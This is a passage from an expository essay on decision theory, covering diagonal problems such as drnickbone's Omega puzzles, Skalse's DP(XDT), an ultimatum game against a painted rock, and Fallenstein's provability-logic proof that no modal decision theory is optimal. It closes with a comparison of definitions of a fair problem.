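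Several commenters compared the argument to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that if a consistent system of axioms is strong enough for arithmetic, and a program can list the axioms, then some true sentence of arithmetic can't be proved from them. If we add that sentence as an axiom, the enlarged system has another true sentence it can't prove. Similarly, if we patched TDT with the rule "in Problem 2, take box 1", Omega could set a new problem by simulating users of the patched theory. The comparison is only an analogy, and one commenter asked for a theorem and a proof instead of plausible arguments. A later proof in provability logic makes a version of the argument exact.

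### A recipe for any theory

Problem 2 needs ten boxes, many simulations and a rule about ties. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse 2021) gives a simpler construction. For any decision theory XDT, it defines a decision problem, DP(XDT), with two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it in this problem, and otherwise holds $2,000. The agent may take either box but not both, and she knows how the boxes were filled.

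XDT might permit only the transparent box, only the opaque box, or either. In each case we can describe a rival theory, YDT, whose users do better. Let *p* be the probability with which a follower of XDT takes the opaque box when XDT leaves the choice open:

| XDT permits | Opaque box holds | Follower of XDT gets | Follower of YDT gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000, from the opaque box |
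| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000, from the transparent box |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 × (1 − p), on average | $1,000, from the transparent box |

In the first two cases YDT simply recommends the opposite of what XDT recommends, and its followers end up $1,000 ahead. In the third case a follower of XDT breaks even with the rival if she happens to take the transparent box for certain. But XDT also permits her to take the opaque box and get nothing, so following XDT doesn't ensure that she does as well as everyone else. (At one point Skalse puts $2,000 in the opaque box when XDT permits taking it with certainty among other options. Under the rule for filling the boxes, it would be empty.)

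A follower of XDT can get at most $1,000, and she gets it for certain only if XDT recommends the transparent box. FDT would recommend that box in DP(FDT), because the opaque box would be empty if the decision procedure output "opaque". A user of CDT who faced DP(FDT) would work this out, take the opaque box and get $2,000.

DP(CDT) is more awkward, because a user of CDT who knows which theory she uses can't settle on what it recommends. If she is confident that CDT recommends only the transparent box, she should expect to find $2,000 in the opaque one, and then CDT recommends the opaque box. If she is confident that it recommends the opaque box, she should expect that box to be empty, and then CDT recommends the transparent one. Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one act. This excludes some theories that philosophers have taken seriously, such as ratificationism,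 which permits only acts that the agent would still prefer once she had decided on them. In some problems, no act passes this test.

Two people who use the same theory can get different advice if they start with different beliefs. Whoever sets the problem can then specify the starting beliefs too, and fill the opaque box according to what the theory permits for an agent who starts with them.

XDT's supporters could also patch their theory. Suppose that XDT recommends the transparent box in DP(XDT), and let XDT+ be the theory that recommends the opaque box there and agrees with XDT everywhere else. Followers of XDT+ get $2,000 in DP(XDT), but we can then construct DP(XDT+), in which they do worse than followers of some other rival. XDT+ is still an improvement in one sense, because if we consider only problems where the payoff depends just on which act the agent chooses, its followers do better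 than XDT's in DP(XDT) and equally well everywhere else. We can improve on XDT+ in the same way, and on each theory after it, so no theory is best in this sense.

DP(XDT) also avoids two common objections to Newcomb's problem. Setting it up only requires calculating what XDT recommends, so it doesn't matter that some people doubt anyone could predict a person's choices well enough. If nobody can calculate what XDT recommends, nobody can use XDT. Everyone in DP(XDT) also has the same options, with the same consequences, whichever theory they use, so the two-boxers' complaint that one-boxers were given better options doesn't apply. Skalse considers several other replies, including that followers of XDT and YDT aren't really facing the same problem.

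A forum commenter's "Prejudiced Omega" is less tidy in this respect. Suppose some theory is best and BestDecisionAgent uses it. Omega offers each agent either $1 or $X. X is 2 for any agent who behaves as BestDecisionAgent would in a separate simulated test, and 100 for everyone else. BestDecisionAgent takes the $X and gets $2, while an agent who behaved differently in the test gets $100. This Omega doesn't read agents' code, but like the mind police it examines agents and treats them differently. As another commenter noted, the winner may also have had to do something foolish in a situation like the test to get her $100. Followers of YDT don't have to act foolishly elsewhere to get their advantage, because YDT can agree with XDT in every other problem.

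### Choosing at random

The usual defence against someone trying to guess your choice is to choose at random. A commenter under *Problematic Problems for TDT* described a simple case with two boxes, in which Omega simulates *you* and puts $100 in the box your simulation didn't take. If your choice is predictable, you never get anything. If you take the first box with probability *p*, and Omega can't foresee how your random choice will turn out, you and your simulation choose independently. You get the $100 when the two choices differ, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest at p = ½, where you get the money half the time.

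Another commenter thought this was why decision theories have to allow random choices. The commenter also thought such problems come up all the time, for example when a thief tries to guess the combination of your safe, or guards try to guess which way you will escape.

Randomising also stops a theory's rivals from outperforming it. Suppose Omega simulates a user of TDT, whoever the real agent is, and puts the $100 in the box that the simulated agent didn't take. If TDT recommends tossing a fair coin, its users win half the time. So does everyone else, because nobody can know how the simulated coin landed.

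In Problem 2, randomising doesn't protect TDT's users, because Omega responds to their probabilities of choosing each box. A random choice hides which box an agent will take, but TDT recommends the probabilities, so anyone who understands the theory can calculate them. When TDT recommends equal probabilities, Omega's rule for ties puts the million in box 1. If Omega broke ties at random, everyone would win 10% of the time and TDT would not be outperformed. Randomising doesn't help in DP(XDT) either, because the opaque box is empty if XDT permits even a small chance of taking it.

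It is unclear whether anyone could build an Omega that follows the least-likely-box rule exactly, because the rule is discontinuous. An arbitrarily small change in the agent's probabilities can change which box gets the money. Suppose there are only two boxes. If the simulated agent takes box 1 with a probability of exactly 50%, the money goes in box 1. If the probability is higher by one part in a trillion, the money goes in box 2.

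Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, argues that we can plausibly rule out predictors like this. He proposes a theory to replace both CDT and EDT, in which an agent deliberates until her credences (her degrees of belief) about what she will do reach an equilibrium, where further deliberation wouldn't change them. He allows predictors that respond to an agent's final credences, but he can guarantee that an equilibrium exists only if they respond continuously. He thinks it very plausible that the physical laws of our world are continuous, and argues that no predictor governed by continuous laws could respond discontinuously.

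If he is right, nobody could build the exact Omega of Problem 2 for agents whose probabilities can vary smoothly. But a continuous predictor could put TDT at nearly the same disadvantage. drnickbone suggested that Omega could run the simulation a billion times and treat the boxes as tied if it found no statistically significant difference between them. The chance that Omega finds a tie varies smoothly with the agent's probabilities, so this predictor doesn't need discontinuous physics. If TDT recommends equal probabilities, Omega will usually find a tie and put the million in box 1, and users of other theories will usually win it.

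A commenter hoped that if Omega had to respond continuously, some recommendation would always keep TDT from being outperformed. With two boxes, there is one. If TDT's users never take box 1, neither does the simulated agent, so the money is certainly there. If they always take box 1, the money is certainly in box 2. As the probability that they take box 1 rises from 0% to 100%, the chance that the money is in box 1 falls continuously from 100% to 0%, so at some point it is exactly 50%. If TDT recommends taking box 1 with the probability that produces this 50% chance, everyone wins half the time, whichever box they take.

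But TDT's users can do slightly better. Omega treats near-ties as ties and puts the money in box 1 when there is a tie, so TDT's users can take box 1 a little more than half the time and the money will usually still be there. With a billion runs, this raises their chance of winning by at most a few thousandths of a percentage point, but a theory that recommends getting as much as possible will still recommend it. Users of other theories will then take box 1 every time and win much more often than TDT's users.

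In other problems it would cost far more to avoid being outperformed. One reader took the Prejudiced Omega to be simulating BestDecisionAgent in the same choice between $1 and $X, with X equal to 100 if the simulated agent takes the $1 and 2 if it takes the $X. Suppose that BestDecisionAgent takes the $1 with probability *p*, independently of its simulation. Its expected payoff is

p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 100 + (1 − p)p × 1 + (1 − p)² × 2 = −98p² + 97p + 2

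This is highest, at about $26, when p = 97/196, just under a half. A rival who always takes the $X then averages $50.50. The average value of X changes smoothly with p, so nothing in this problem is discontinuous. BestDecisionAgent can avoid being outperformed only if she always takes the $X, and then everyone gets $2. As in Problem 1, an agent who insists on doing as well as everyone else has to give up most of her own money.

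If Omega can read the agent's program, it may not need to run a billion simulations. It could instead, drnickbone suggested, prove that the probabilities are equal by checking where the program calls for random numbers. This might be difficult, because a program can ask for more random numbers depending on the ones it has already received. But the proof is easy if the program just picks a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. Continuous physics doesn't prevent this, because a program is a finite string of symbols, and ordinary computers store each symbol as one of a few physical states that are far enough apart to distinguish. Arntzenius's argument is therefore stronger for agents whose credences are smoothly varying physical quantities, as they may be in a brain. The argument doesn't affect DP(XDT), which someone could set up by working out XDT's advice with pencil and paper.

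### When the punisher is another player

An ordinary opponent in a game can do what Omega does. The forum post *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* shows this with a symmetrical variant of the ultimatum game. In the original game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In the variant, two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, both players get what they named. Otherwise neither gets anything.

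Suppose your opponent uses a logical decision theory (LDT). According to the post, if you use CDT, she will name $9 and leave you $1. She can foresee that you will settle for whatever she leaves, since $1 is better than nothing. If you also use LDT, you and she are in the same position and will do equally well on average. You have at most $10 to share, so you can expect at most $5.

If a rock with "$9" painted on it takes your place, your opponent can't persuade or frighten it, so the best she can do is name $1, and the rock "gets" $9. The post defines rationality as winning and concludes that the rock is more rational than an LDT user in this game.

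You couldn't get the $9 by imitating the rock. If you resolved to name $9 whatever happened, or built a robot to do it for you, your opponent, who also uses LDT, would see why you had done so and name more than $1, leaving you both with nothing. She gives in only to a rock that nobody put there to exploit her. The post uses this case against the idea that users of LDT can never be punished for their theory because they can always act like whichever agent their environment favours.

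The post then generalizes the argument to any agent X. Consider what X does when it plays against the $9 rock.

1. **X always names $1.** Let the problem be to play against a copy of X. By symmetry, X gets at most $5 on average. The $9 rock gets $9.
2. **X sometimes names more than $1.** Let the problem be to play against the $9 rock. X gets nothing whenever it names more than $1, so it averages less than $1. A rock with "$1" painted on it always gets $1.

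One of these must be true of X, so every agent does worse than some other agent in some problem. In the second case the opponent is a rock, so X loses without anyone predicting or inspecting anything.

Some commenters replied that LDT users wouldn't always give in to the rock, citing a solution by Yudkowsky in which they accept greedy demands only some of the time. If an agent gives in to a demand for $9 with a probability just below 5/9, the demand brings in slightly less than $5 on average, so an opponent would do better to propose an even split. This makes the agent much harder to exploit, but as the author answered, it puts the agent in the second case. Against a real $9 rock, the agent averages less than 56 cents, while the $1 rock gets a dollar.

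Another reader objected to the standard that the post seemed to use, arguing that a rational player has to do as well as any other agent would have done in her place, not as well as her opponent. A $9 rock facing another $9 rock gets nothing. The reader's standard is the right one, though it is easy to forget when a $9 rock gets $9 against a user of LDT. The proof meets this standard. In the first case, the $9 rock takes X's place against a copy of X and gets $9, where X would have got at most $5. In the second, the $1 rock takes X's place against the $9 rock. The reader did not dispute the general conclusion.

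It is less clear which agents should count as possible replacements. A commenter pointed out that a designer building a player to face a user of LDT can't choose to send a natural $9 rock. A rock she sends because rocks do well in this game is not a natural one, and the opponent will give in to it so rarely that it averages slightly less than $5. A player that uses LDT does at least as well as anything else she could send. This is a good reply when the opponent's response depends on how a player came to name $9. It doesn't help in the second case, because a designer whose player will face a $9 rock can send a rock with "$1" painted on it, and the $9 rock responds the same way whether or not that rock is natural.

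## A formal proof, and what a theory can still achieve

The commenter who wanted a theorem and a proof instead of plausible arguments eventually got both. The tools came from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which studied programs that read each other's source code before playing the game. The paper used a logic of provability to build programs that can cooperate without having identical code, but never cooperate with a program that betrays them. Benja Fallenstein, a co-author, then used the same logic to formalize drnickbone's argument, and called the diagonal problems in the proof "evil".

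### A logic of provability

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, PA can also prove statements about what a program will output and about what PA itself can prove. The symbol □, or "box", means "it is provable in PA that". If *p* is the sentence "the agent presses button 1", then □*p* means that PA proves that she presses it.

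The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction and ¬ means "not". So □⊥ means PA is inconsistent, and ¬□⊥ means it is consistent. Nearly all mathematicians believe PA is consistent, but if they are right, PA can't prove it. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which applies to every sufficiently strong mathematical theory, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains.

Logicians have studied provability logic since the early 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. Gödel–Löb logic (GL) is ordinary propositional logic plus rules for reasoning with □. A formula is provable in GL exactly when PA proves every sentence of arithmetic we can get by filling in the formula's letters. The forum post *A primer on provability logic* recommends using this fact instead of GL's official rules, because anyone who can argue that something holds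 in PA can conclude that it holds in GL.

GL also has a **fixed-point theorem**, which lets us define a sentence in terms of itself. Suppose that F(p) is a formula in which p appears only inside boxes. Then there is a sentence H, which doesn't contain p, such that GL proves

H ↔ F(H)

The symbol ↔ means "if and only if". Any two sentences that satisfy this condition are provably equivalent, and a computer program can find such a sentence. For example, if F(p) is ¬□p, H is equivalent to "PA does not prove H". Gödel used a sentence like this, and it is equivalent to ¬□⊥. The theorem fails if p can appear outside a box. If F(p) were ¬p, H would have to be equivalent to its own negation, which is impossible.

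### Problems and theories as formulas

A machine has two buttons and two prizes, one better than the other. The agent presses one button and gets one prize. Let *a* mean that she presses button 1 (if *a* is false, she presses button 2). Let *u* mean that she gets the better prize (if *u* is false, she gets the worse one).

A **modal decision problem** is a formula P(a) that gives the condition for getting the better prize. If P(a) is simply a, the better prize goes to anyone who presses button 1. A **modal decision theory** is a formula T(u) that gives the condition for pressing button 1. In T(u), u may appear only inside boxes. Fallenstein's definitions allow any finite number of actions and any finite ranking of outcomes, but two actions and two outcomes are enough to show how the proof works.

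The theory can mention u only inside boxes because its agent learns about her world through proofs. Vladimir Slepnev wrote Newcomb's problem as a program that runs the agent's code once to fill the opaque box and again to see which boxes she takes. If her code ran the world's program to see how much she would get, the two programs would keep calling each other and never finish. She can avoid this by looking for proofs about the world's program instead of running it.

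If u could appear outside a box, some problems would also have no answer. Suppose an agent presses button 1 exactly when she won't get the better prize, and pressing button 1 earns the better prize. Then she presses button 1 if and only if she doesn't press it. With a box, her rule becomes "press button 1 unless PA proves that I will get the better prize". If A is the sentence "she presses button 1", then A ↔ ¬□A, so A is Gödel's sentence again. It is therefore equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is true. She presses button 1 and gets the better prize, although PA can't prove that she will.

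In general, when a follower of T faces problem P, her action A satisfies

A ↔ T(P(A))

The fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an A exists and that all solutions are equivalent, so every modal theory gives definite advice in every modal problem. This avoids the difficulty with DP(CDT), where a user of CDT couldn't settle on what her own theory recommends.

Fallenstein counts a problem as fair if any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. In symbols:

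(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

If GL proves this formula, the problem is **provably extensional**. This is always the case when a appears in P(a) only outside boxes, because the prize then depends only on whether a is true. Whether fairness should mean extensionality is a separate question.

It can fail when a appears inside a box. Suppose the machine gives the better prize only if PA *proves* that the agent presses button 1. Alice always presses button 1. Beth presses it if PA is consistent, and otherwise presses button 2. Both press button 1, but PA can't prove that Beth does, so only Alice gets the better prize.

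### The evil problem

For any modal decision theory T, Fallenstein constructs a provably extensional problem in which an agent that follows T gets the worse prize and another agent gets the better one.

1. **Work out what T recommends.** Suppose that the machine contains a record of one button, and gives the better prize to anyone who presses the other button. If *b* means that the record is of button 1, the condition for the better prize is ¬(a ↔ b). We want the record to match what T recommends to someone using this same machine. By the fixed-point theorem, there is a sentence B such that B ↔ T(¬(B ↔ B)).
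2. **Build the machine.** Let P(a) be ¬(a ↔ B). The letter a is not inside a box, so this problem is provably extensional.
3. **Let a follower of T use it.** Her action A satisfies A ↔ T(¬(A ↔ B)). By step 1, B is a solution, and all solutions are equivalent, so A ↔ B. She presses the recorded button and gets the worse prize.
4. **Let a rival use it.** The rival's theory is ¬B, which means pressing whichever button isn't on the record. She gets the better prize.

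In step 1, B ↔ B is always true, so ¬(B ↔ B) is a contradiction. So B only describes what T recommends to someone who provably can't get the better prize. T's followers are in this position because the record will match whichever button T recommends.

The rival has a poor theory. B is a fixed sentence, so she presses the same button on every machine, whatever the prizes are.

Fallenstein proved that for every modal decision theory, there is a provably extensional problem in which another modal decision theory gets a better outcome. So **no modal decision theory is optimal on all provably extensional problems**. The theorem uses only a ranking of outcomes, not probabilities or amounts of utility, so it doesn't show that any theory loses often or by much. A theory that loses to a rival in one problem may do better than that rival in nearly every other.

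### How a proof-searching agent loses

Slepnev proposed a version of UDT in this logic, known as modal UDT. Its users go through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, through the actions in order. They look for a proof that taking the action leads to the outcome, and they take the first action for which they find one. If there is no such proof for any outcome, they take action 1. With two buttons and two prizes, a user looks for proofs of four sentences, in this order:

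1. If I press button 1, I get the better prize.
2. If I press button 2, I get the better prize.
3. If I press button 1, I get the worse prize.
4. If I press button 2, I get the worse prize.

Assuming PA's axioms are true, PA proves only true sentences. So when the user finds a proof and acts on it, she gets the prize the proof led her to expect.

PA can prove that she will get the worse prize on the evil machine built for modal UDT. There is no proof of sentence 1 or 2, because she would act on one and get the better prize, which is impossible. She finds a proof of sentence 3, because she gets the worse prize whatever she does. So she presses button 1, and someone who always presses button 2 gets the better prize.

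A user of modal UDT can also lose when the machine's prizes don't depend on anyone's theory. Suppose the machine gives the better prize for button 1 if PA is consistent and for button 2 if it is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so everyone who presses button 1 gets the better prize, but the user of modal UDT presses button 2 and gets the worse one.

If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including sentence 1, and she would press button 1. PA can prove this about her. It follows that if she presses button 2, PA is consistent and she gets the worse prize, so PA proves sentence 4. PA can't prove sentence 1, because the proof would also show that PA is consistent if she presses button 1. PA would then prove its own consistency, which it can't do. Nor can PA prove sentence 2 or 3, because she would act on the proof and the sentence she acted on would be false. So she presses button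 2, knowing that she will get the worse prize.

This problem is much less troubling than the evil one, because we know how to help her. If she adds "PA is consistent" to her axioms, she can prove sentence 1 immediately, and she presses button 1.

### Optimal with the right axioms

Fallenstein proved that this remedy works in general. For every provably extensional problem, there is a finite set of true axioms such that an agent using modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get if it searches for proofs in PA plus those axioms. Kenny Easwaran, Nate Soares and Fallenstein had already proved a version for agents that search only for proofs up to a certain length.

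In a provably extensional problem, each action leads to one outcome, whoever takes it. We can therefore add axioms that state which outcome each action leads to. With these axioms, the agent can prove which action is best. She can't find a proof earlier in her search that some action leads to a better outcome, because no action does, and true axioms prove only true sentences.

The added axioms are the answers, which may seem like cheating. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger version, which Paul Christiano had suggested. In a provably extensional problem, users of modal UDT do at least as well as users of a rival theory if the modal UDT users' axioms are enough to prove what the rival's users do and what they get. Suppose a rival presses button 2 and gets the better prize. Anyone else who pressed button 2 would get it too, because the problem is extensional. The user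 of modal UDT can prove this, so she will press button 2 unless she has already found something at least as good.

A comment under the post describes a further improvement by Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff. A strong enough consistency axiom can replace the special axioms for each problem. Let axiom 1 state that PA is consistent, axiom 2 that PA plus axiom 1 is consistent, and so on. For any sentence built only from boxes, ⊥ and connectives such as "and" and "not", some axiom in this sequence lets us prove or disprove it. So for each provably extensional problem, a user of modal UDT does as well as possible if she adds an axiom from far enough along the sequence. Axiom 1 is enough for the machine whose prizes depend on PA's consistency. A calculation in GL shows that it is also enough to win on the evil machine that defeats modal UDT with PA alone.

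It might seem that the two theorems contradict each other, since no theory is always optimal and yet modal UDT can be made optimal in any provably extensional problem. But they put "for every" and "there is" in different places:

- For **every theory**, there is a problem in which it isn't optimal.
- For **every problem**, there is a version of modal UDT that is optimal in it.

Given a problem, we can choose axioms that suit it, but no single set of axioms suits every problem. Once we have chosen the axioms, we have a particular theory, and Fallenstein can build an evil machine for that theory too.

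We can't avoid this by giving the agent the missing fact in advance. Suppose her axioms included "the machine built to defeat someone with my axioms has button 1 on its record". She would prove that pressing button 2 gets the better prize, so she would press it. But then the machine would have button 2 on its record and her axiom would be false, so no true set of axioms can include this fact about its own user.

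If she also used the whole infinite sequence of consistency axioms, she would do as well as possible in every provably extensional modal problem. Fallenstein's first theorem implies that no formula T(u) of the kind defined above can describe what she does, so she isn't using a modal decision theory. But someone could build an evil machine for her as well in a richer language that can express what is provable from her whole set of axioms.

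The optimality theorem also requires its condition to be provable, not just true. Fallenstein describes a machine with three prizes. Pressing button 2 always gives the middle prize. Pressing button 1 gives the best prize, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't press button 1, in which case it gives the worst. PA never proves this about an agent who presses button 1, so everyone who presses it gets the best prize. But PA can't prove that everyone who presses the same button gets the same prize, so the theorem doesn't apply.

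An agent that uses modal UDT with PA alone presses button 2. Fallenstein shows that PA proves that if this agent presses button 1, it gets the worst prize. The proof uses Löb's theorem, by which PA proves p whenever it proves "if p is provable, then p is true". This conditional about the worst prize is true only because the agent doesn't press button 1, so it is a bad guide to what would happen if the agent did. This is a more serious criticism of modal UDT than losing on the evil machine, because the agent would get a better prize if it had a better way of reasoning about what would happen if it pressed button 1.

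### Does the winner only think for longer?

Christiano objected that evil problems rely on a computational trick. To win at a problem designed to defeat UDT, a user of CDT has to work out what a user of UDT does and then do something else, so she has to think for longer than the user of UDT. If she does better, that is no more surprising than someone with eleven years to think doing better than someone with ten.

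Christiano therefore proposed a weaker standard, under which we tell the user of UDT what her competitor chose and ask whether she can do at least as well. If the problem is extensional, she can copy her competitor and get the same outcome. On this view, the user of CDT had been winning because she knew something the user of UDT didn't, not because she was wiser.

This explains how someone could win on evil machines *reliably*, but the theorem doesn't require a reliable winner. The agent who always presses button 2 beats the user of modal UDT without thinking. She is lucky that her machine gives the better prize for button 2, and she would lose on one that gave it for button 1. Her win isn't evidence of wisdom, so her case supports Christiano's conclusion, even though his explanation doesn't fit her.

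Christiano then found a counterexample to his own weaker standard. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains $1 million if a user of UDT would take only that box after learning that the user of CDT takes both. The user of CDT can't affect this, so she takes both boxes. The user of UDT learns that she does, and has two options:

| User of UDT, after the hint | User of UDT gets | User of CDT gets |
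|---|---|---|
| Takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The user of UDT takes one box and ends up with $1,000 less than her competitor. She knows exactly what her competitor does, but as in drnickbone's first problem, she could earn the same amount only by giving up $999,000. It wouldn't help to tell her how much the user of CDT earns, either, if the contents of the box depended on how she reacted. If she believed that people who take both boxes get $1,001,000, she would take both, the box would be empty, and what she was told would be false.

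Christiano's objection works against Fallenstein's original machine, where one extra fact is enough to win, but not against every diagonal problem. In his Newcomb example, the loser has all the information she could use and still earns less than someone else.

But it is hard to say what she should have done differently. Fallenstein distinguishes two ways to ask whether an agent could have done better. One is to replace her with someone who uses another theory, and on the evil machine the replacement can win. The other is to keep her and ask what would have happened if her theory had recommended the other button. The record would then have been different too, and she would still have got the worse prize. The theorem that no modal theory is always optimal is about replacing the agent, so it doesn't show that the agent made a mistake.

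### What the predictor has to calculate

The builder of an evil machine has to find out what T recommends to people who use the machine. For modal theories, this is always possible in principle. One program can find the sentence B in step 1, and another can determine whether any given formula is provable in GL. The builder can try one consistency axiom after another until one settles whether B is true.

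The calculation may take a long time. *A primer on provability logic* notes that deciding whether a formula is provable in GL is PSPACE-complete, which means that every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the formula's length. But the formulas may be short in practice. Mihaly Barasz and Herreshoff wrote a program that calculates what two agents of this kind do when they meet, and it was fast enough to check the examples in their paper on the prisoner's dilemma.

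Users of modal UDT have to know when no proof exists, but someone who searched through proofs one by one might never know when to give up. Following the theory step by step therefore requires a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. The builder of the machine doesn't need one, because she can calculate what modal UDT recommends from its formula without carrying out the search.

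But the builder can't decide in advance how many consistency axioms she will need. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows that even a predictor that uses PA with a hundred levels of consistency axioms will sometimes fail to prove what a user of modal UDT does. The post discusses giving the predictor all true statements up to some level of logical complexity.

Outside GL, a predictor isn't guaranteed to be able to work out what a theory recommends. If the theory is an ordinary program that always stops, the predictor can run it, but needs enough computing time to finish before the agent chooses. If the agent computes for ten years on the world's largest computer, a predictor with a laptop and one afternoon can't keep up unless it finds a shortcut. If a theory requires calculations that no program can do, such as finding out whether arbitrary programs stop, the predictor may need to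 be able to do them too. Ordinary people and computers couldn't follow such a theory exactly either.

Modal theories always recommend a definite action, so the theorem doesn't cover agents who choose at random. Christiano suggested that evil problems would disappear if agents could choose at random and the world couldn't observe the outcomes. Fallenstein replied with drnickbone's ten-box problem, where choosing at random doesn't help. To set that problem, Omega has to calculate the theory's probabilities precisely enough to tell which is lowest, but it doesn't have to predict the random outcome.

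## Whether these problems are fair tests of a theory

Supporters of FDT reply to all these predictors and machines that a test of decision theories should measure how well people choose. If someone instead pays people according to how they reach their choices, the losses of a theory's users shouldn't count against it. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no theory is safe from someone who punishes its users. Users of CDT do worse than users of FDT if someone punishes them for using CDT, but this hardly tells us which theory is better for making decisions. Nor would it count against CDT if a game punished everyone who makes a sensible choice in some other problem.

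Yudkowsky and Soares therefore accept that no theory is perfect in every scenario. They claim that one theory might match or beat every rival in *fair* problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. They think FDT is a promising candidate, and report that they couldn't construct an intuitively fair problem in which it loses to a rival.

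A footnote to this claim describes an awkward case in which Fiona uses FDT and Carl uses CDT. Someone has a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, but Carl might win. The punisher responds only to acts, so the game seems to meet the informal definition of fairness, yet Yudkowsky and Soares find it intuitively unfair to Fiona. They would rather compare her result with Carl's in a game where he has to act differently from a copy of himself. But they don't know whether every problem has such a counterpart, or how to find one in a principled way.

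The game in the footnote is a diagonal problem, so the reply works only if some better definition of fairness excludes diagonal problems and still allows Newcomb's problem.

### Which facts about an agent may matter

The strictest definition lets payoffs depend on the act alone:

payoff = f(act)

The function f, which determines an agent's payoff from its action, can also depend on the weather or a coin toss, but it must be the same for every agent. Someone who pays $10 for pressing the left button and nothing for pressing the right one is fair by this standard. Newcomb's predictor isn't, because the agent's payoff depends on a prediction of its choice as well as on the choice itself.

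A looser definition lets payoffs depend on the act and a forecast of it:

payoff = f(act, forecast of that act)

According to a commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT*, Yudkowsky's paper on TDT defines a fair test roughly as one whose outcome depends on what you do and what others predict you will do, but not on what you are. The prediction also has to be equally reliable for all agents, however they make their decision, and in some versions of Newcomb's problem it isn't. In Nozick's original version, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will choose by tossing a coin. An agent who takes only the opaque box because her coin landed heads therefore gets nothing, while one who takes it after careful thought gets the million.

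Other predictors rely on facts that have nothing to do with how anyone decides. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box and English people both, and that the predictor knows this. If the predictor goes by nationality, an English woman who takes only the opaque box will find it empty. MacAskill thinks FDT would recommend taking both boxes here, since the predictor isn't modelling anyone's reasoning.

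We could also let payoffs depend on the whole disposition:

payoff = f(what the agent would do in each situation)

This is close to the definition in Yudkowsky's 2017 wiki entry *Fair problem class*, which lets payoffs depend on an agent's choices and policies, but not directly on the algorithm behind them. Paying $10 to anyone who chooses X is fair, but paying only those who choose X because it comes first in the alphabet is not. This definition admits the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where payoffs depend on what people would do if they saw both boxes full. But if the definition also counts what people would do in *other* problems, it admits a predictor who pays a million dollars to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Users of FDT get nothing from her, so a class this wide includes a problem where FDT is beaten. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude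 her by counting only behaviour in the problem at hand.

Finally, Fallenstein's condition of extensionality requires that any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. Newcomb's problem meets it if the predictor is perfect, because everyone who takes one box gets the million. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one in a hundred of them finds the box empty, so the condition has to compare average payoffs instead.

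### When two people face the same problem

Skalse approaches fairness from another direction. A theory is outperformed only if its users earn less than others *in the same problem*, so we need to know what makes two people's situations the same. Skalse distinguishes three kinds of equivalence:

- **Physical:** the two environments have the same states and the same available acts, the acts have the same consequences, and the outcomes are worth the same.
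- **Experiential:** the two people make identical observations before they decide.
- **Epistemic:** the two people assign the same probability to every proposition when they decide.

People in the same physical situation usually see, and so believe, the same things, but not in DP(XDT), where the opaque box holds $2,000 unless XDT permits taking it. Followers of XDT and of a rival theory face the same boxes with the same contents. But a follower of XDT who knows which theory she uses thinks that if she turns out to take the opaque box, it will be empty. A follower of the rival theory has no reason to think this about her own choice. If only epistemically equivalent situations count as the same problem, the two face different problems, and DP(XDT) doesn't show that XDT is outperformed.

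Skalse thinks this reply might work, but notes that it would also disqualify some versions of Newcomb's problem. If users of EDT and CDT know their own theories, they can foresee which boxes they will take and infer what the predictor has done. The EDT user then expects a million in the opaque box, and the CDT user expects nothing. They could be in the same epistemic state only if they couldn't predict their own choices. FDT's supporters could use the reply to reject DP(FDT) as an unfair test, but they could then no longer use Newcomb's problem as evidence against CDT users who can predict their own choices.

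Taken literally, the condition is even stricter. Carl and Fiona would never face the same problem, even if each had a choice between $5 and $10, because they give different probabilities to the proposition "I use CDT".

### Applying the definitions

In the table, "yes" means the problem meets the definition. For the three kinds of equivalence, it means users of rival theories count as facing the same problem. The table assumes that Newcomb's predictor is perfect and that the agents know their own theories. In drnickbone's Problem 1, Omega fills Newcomb's boxes based on what a simulated TDT user does. In the ultimatum game, an LDT user gives in to a rock with "$9" painted on it, but not to a player who imitates the rock.

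| | Newcomb's problem | Mind police | Problem 1 | DP(XDT) | Ultimatum game against LDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Act and forecast | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whole disposition | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Extensionality | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Physical equivalence | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Experiential equivalence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
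| Epistemic equivalence | No | No | No | No | No |

The four definitions based on behaviour exclude the mind police, who would treat an EDT program and a lookup table differently even if the two always made the same choices. But all four also admit Problem 1 and DP(XDT), because nobody in those problems looks at the agent. The two diagonal problems even meet the stricter standard that payoffs depend only on the act, which Newcomb's problem fails. So a causal decision theorist who rejects Newcomb's problem by that standard can't reject DP(CDT) on the same grounds.

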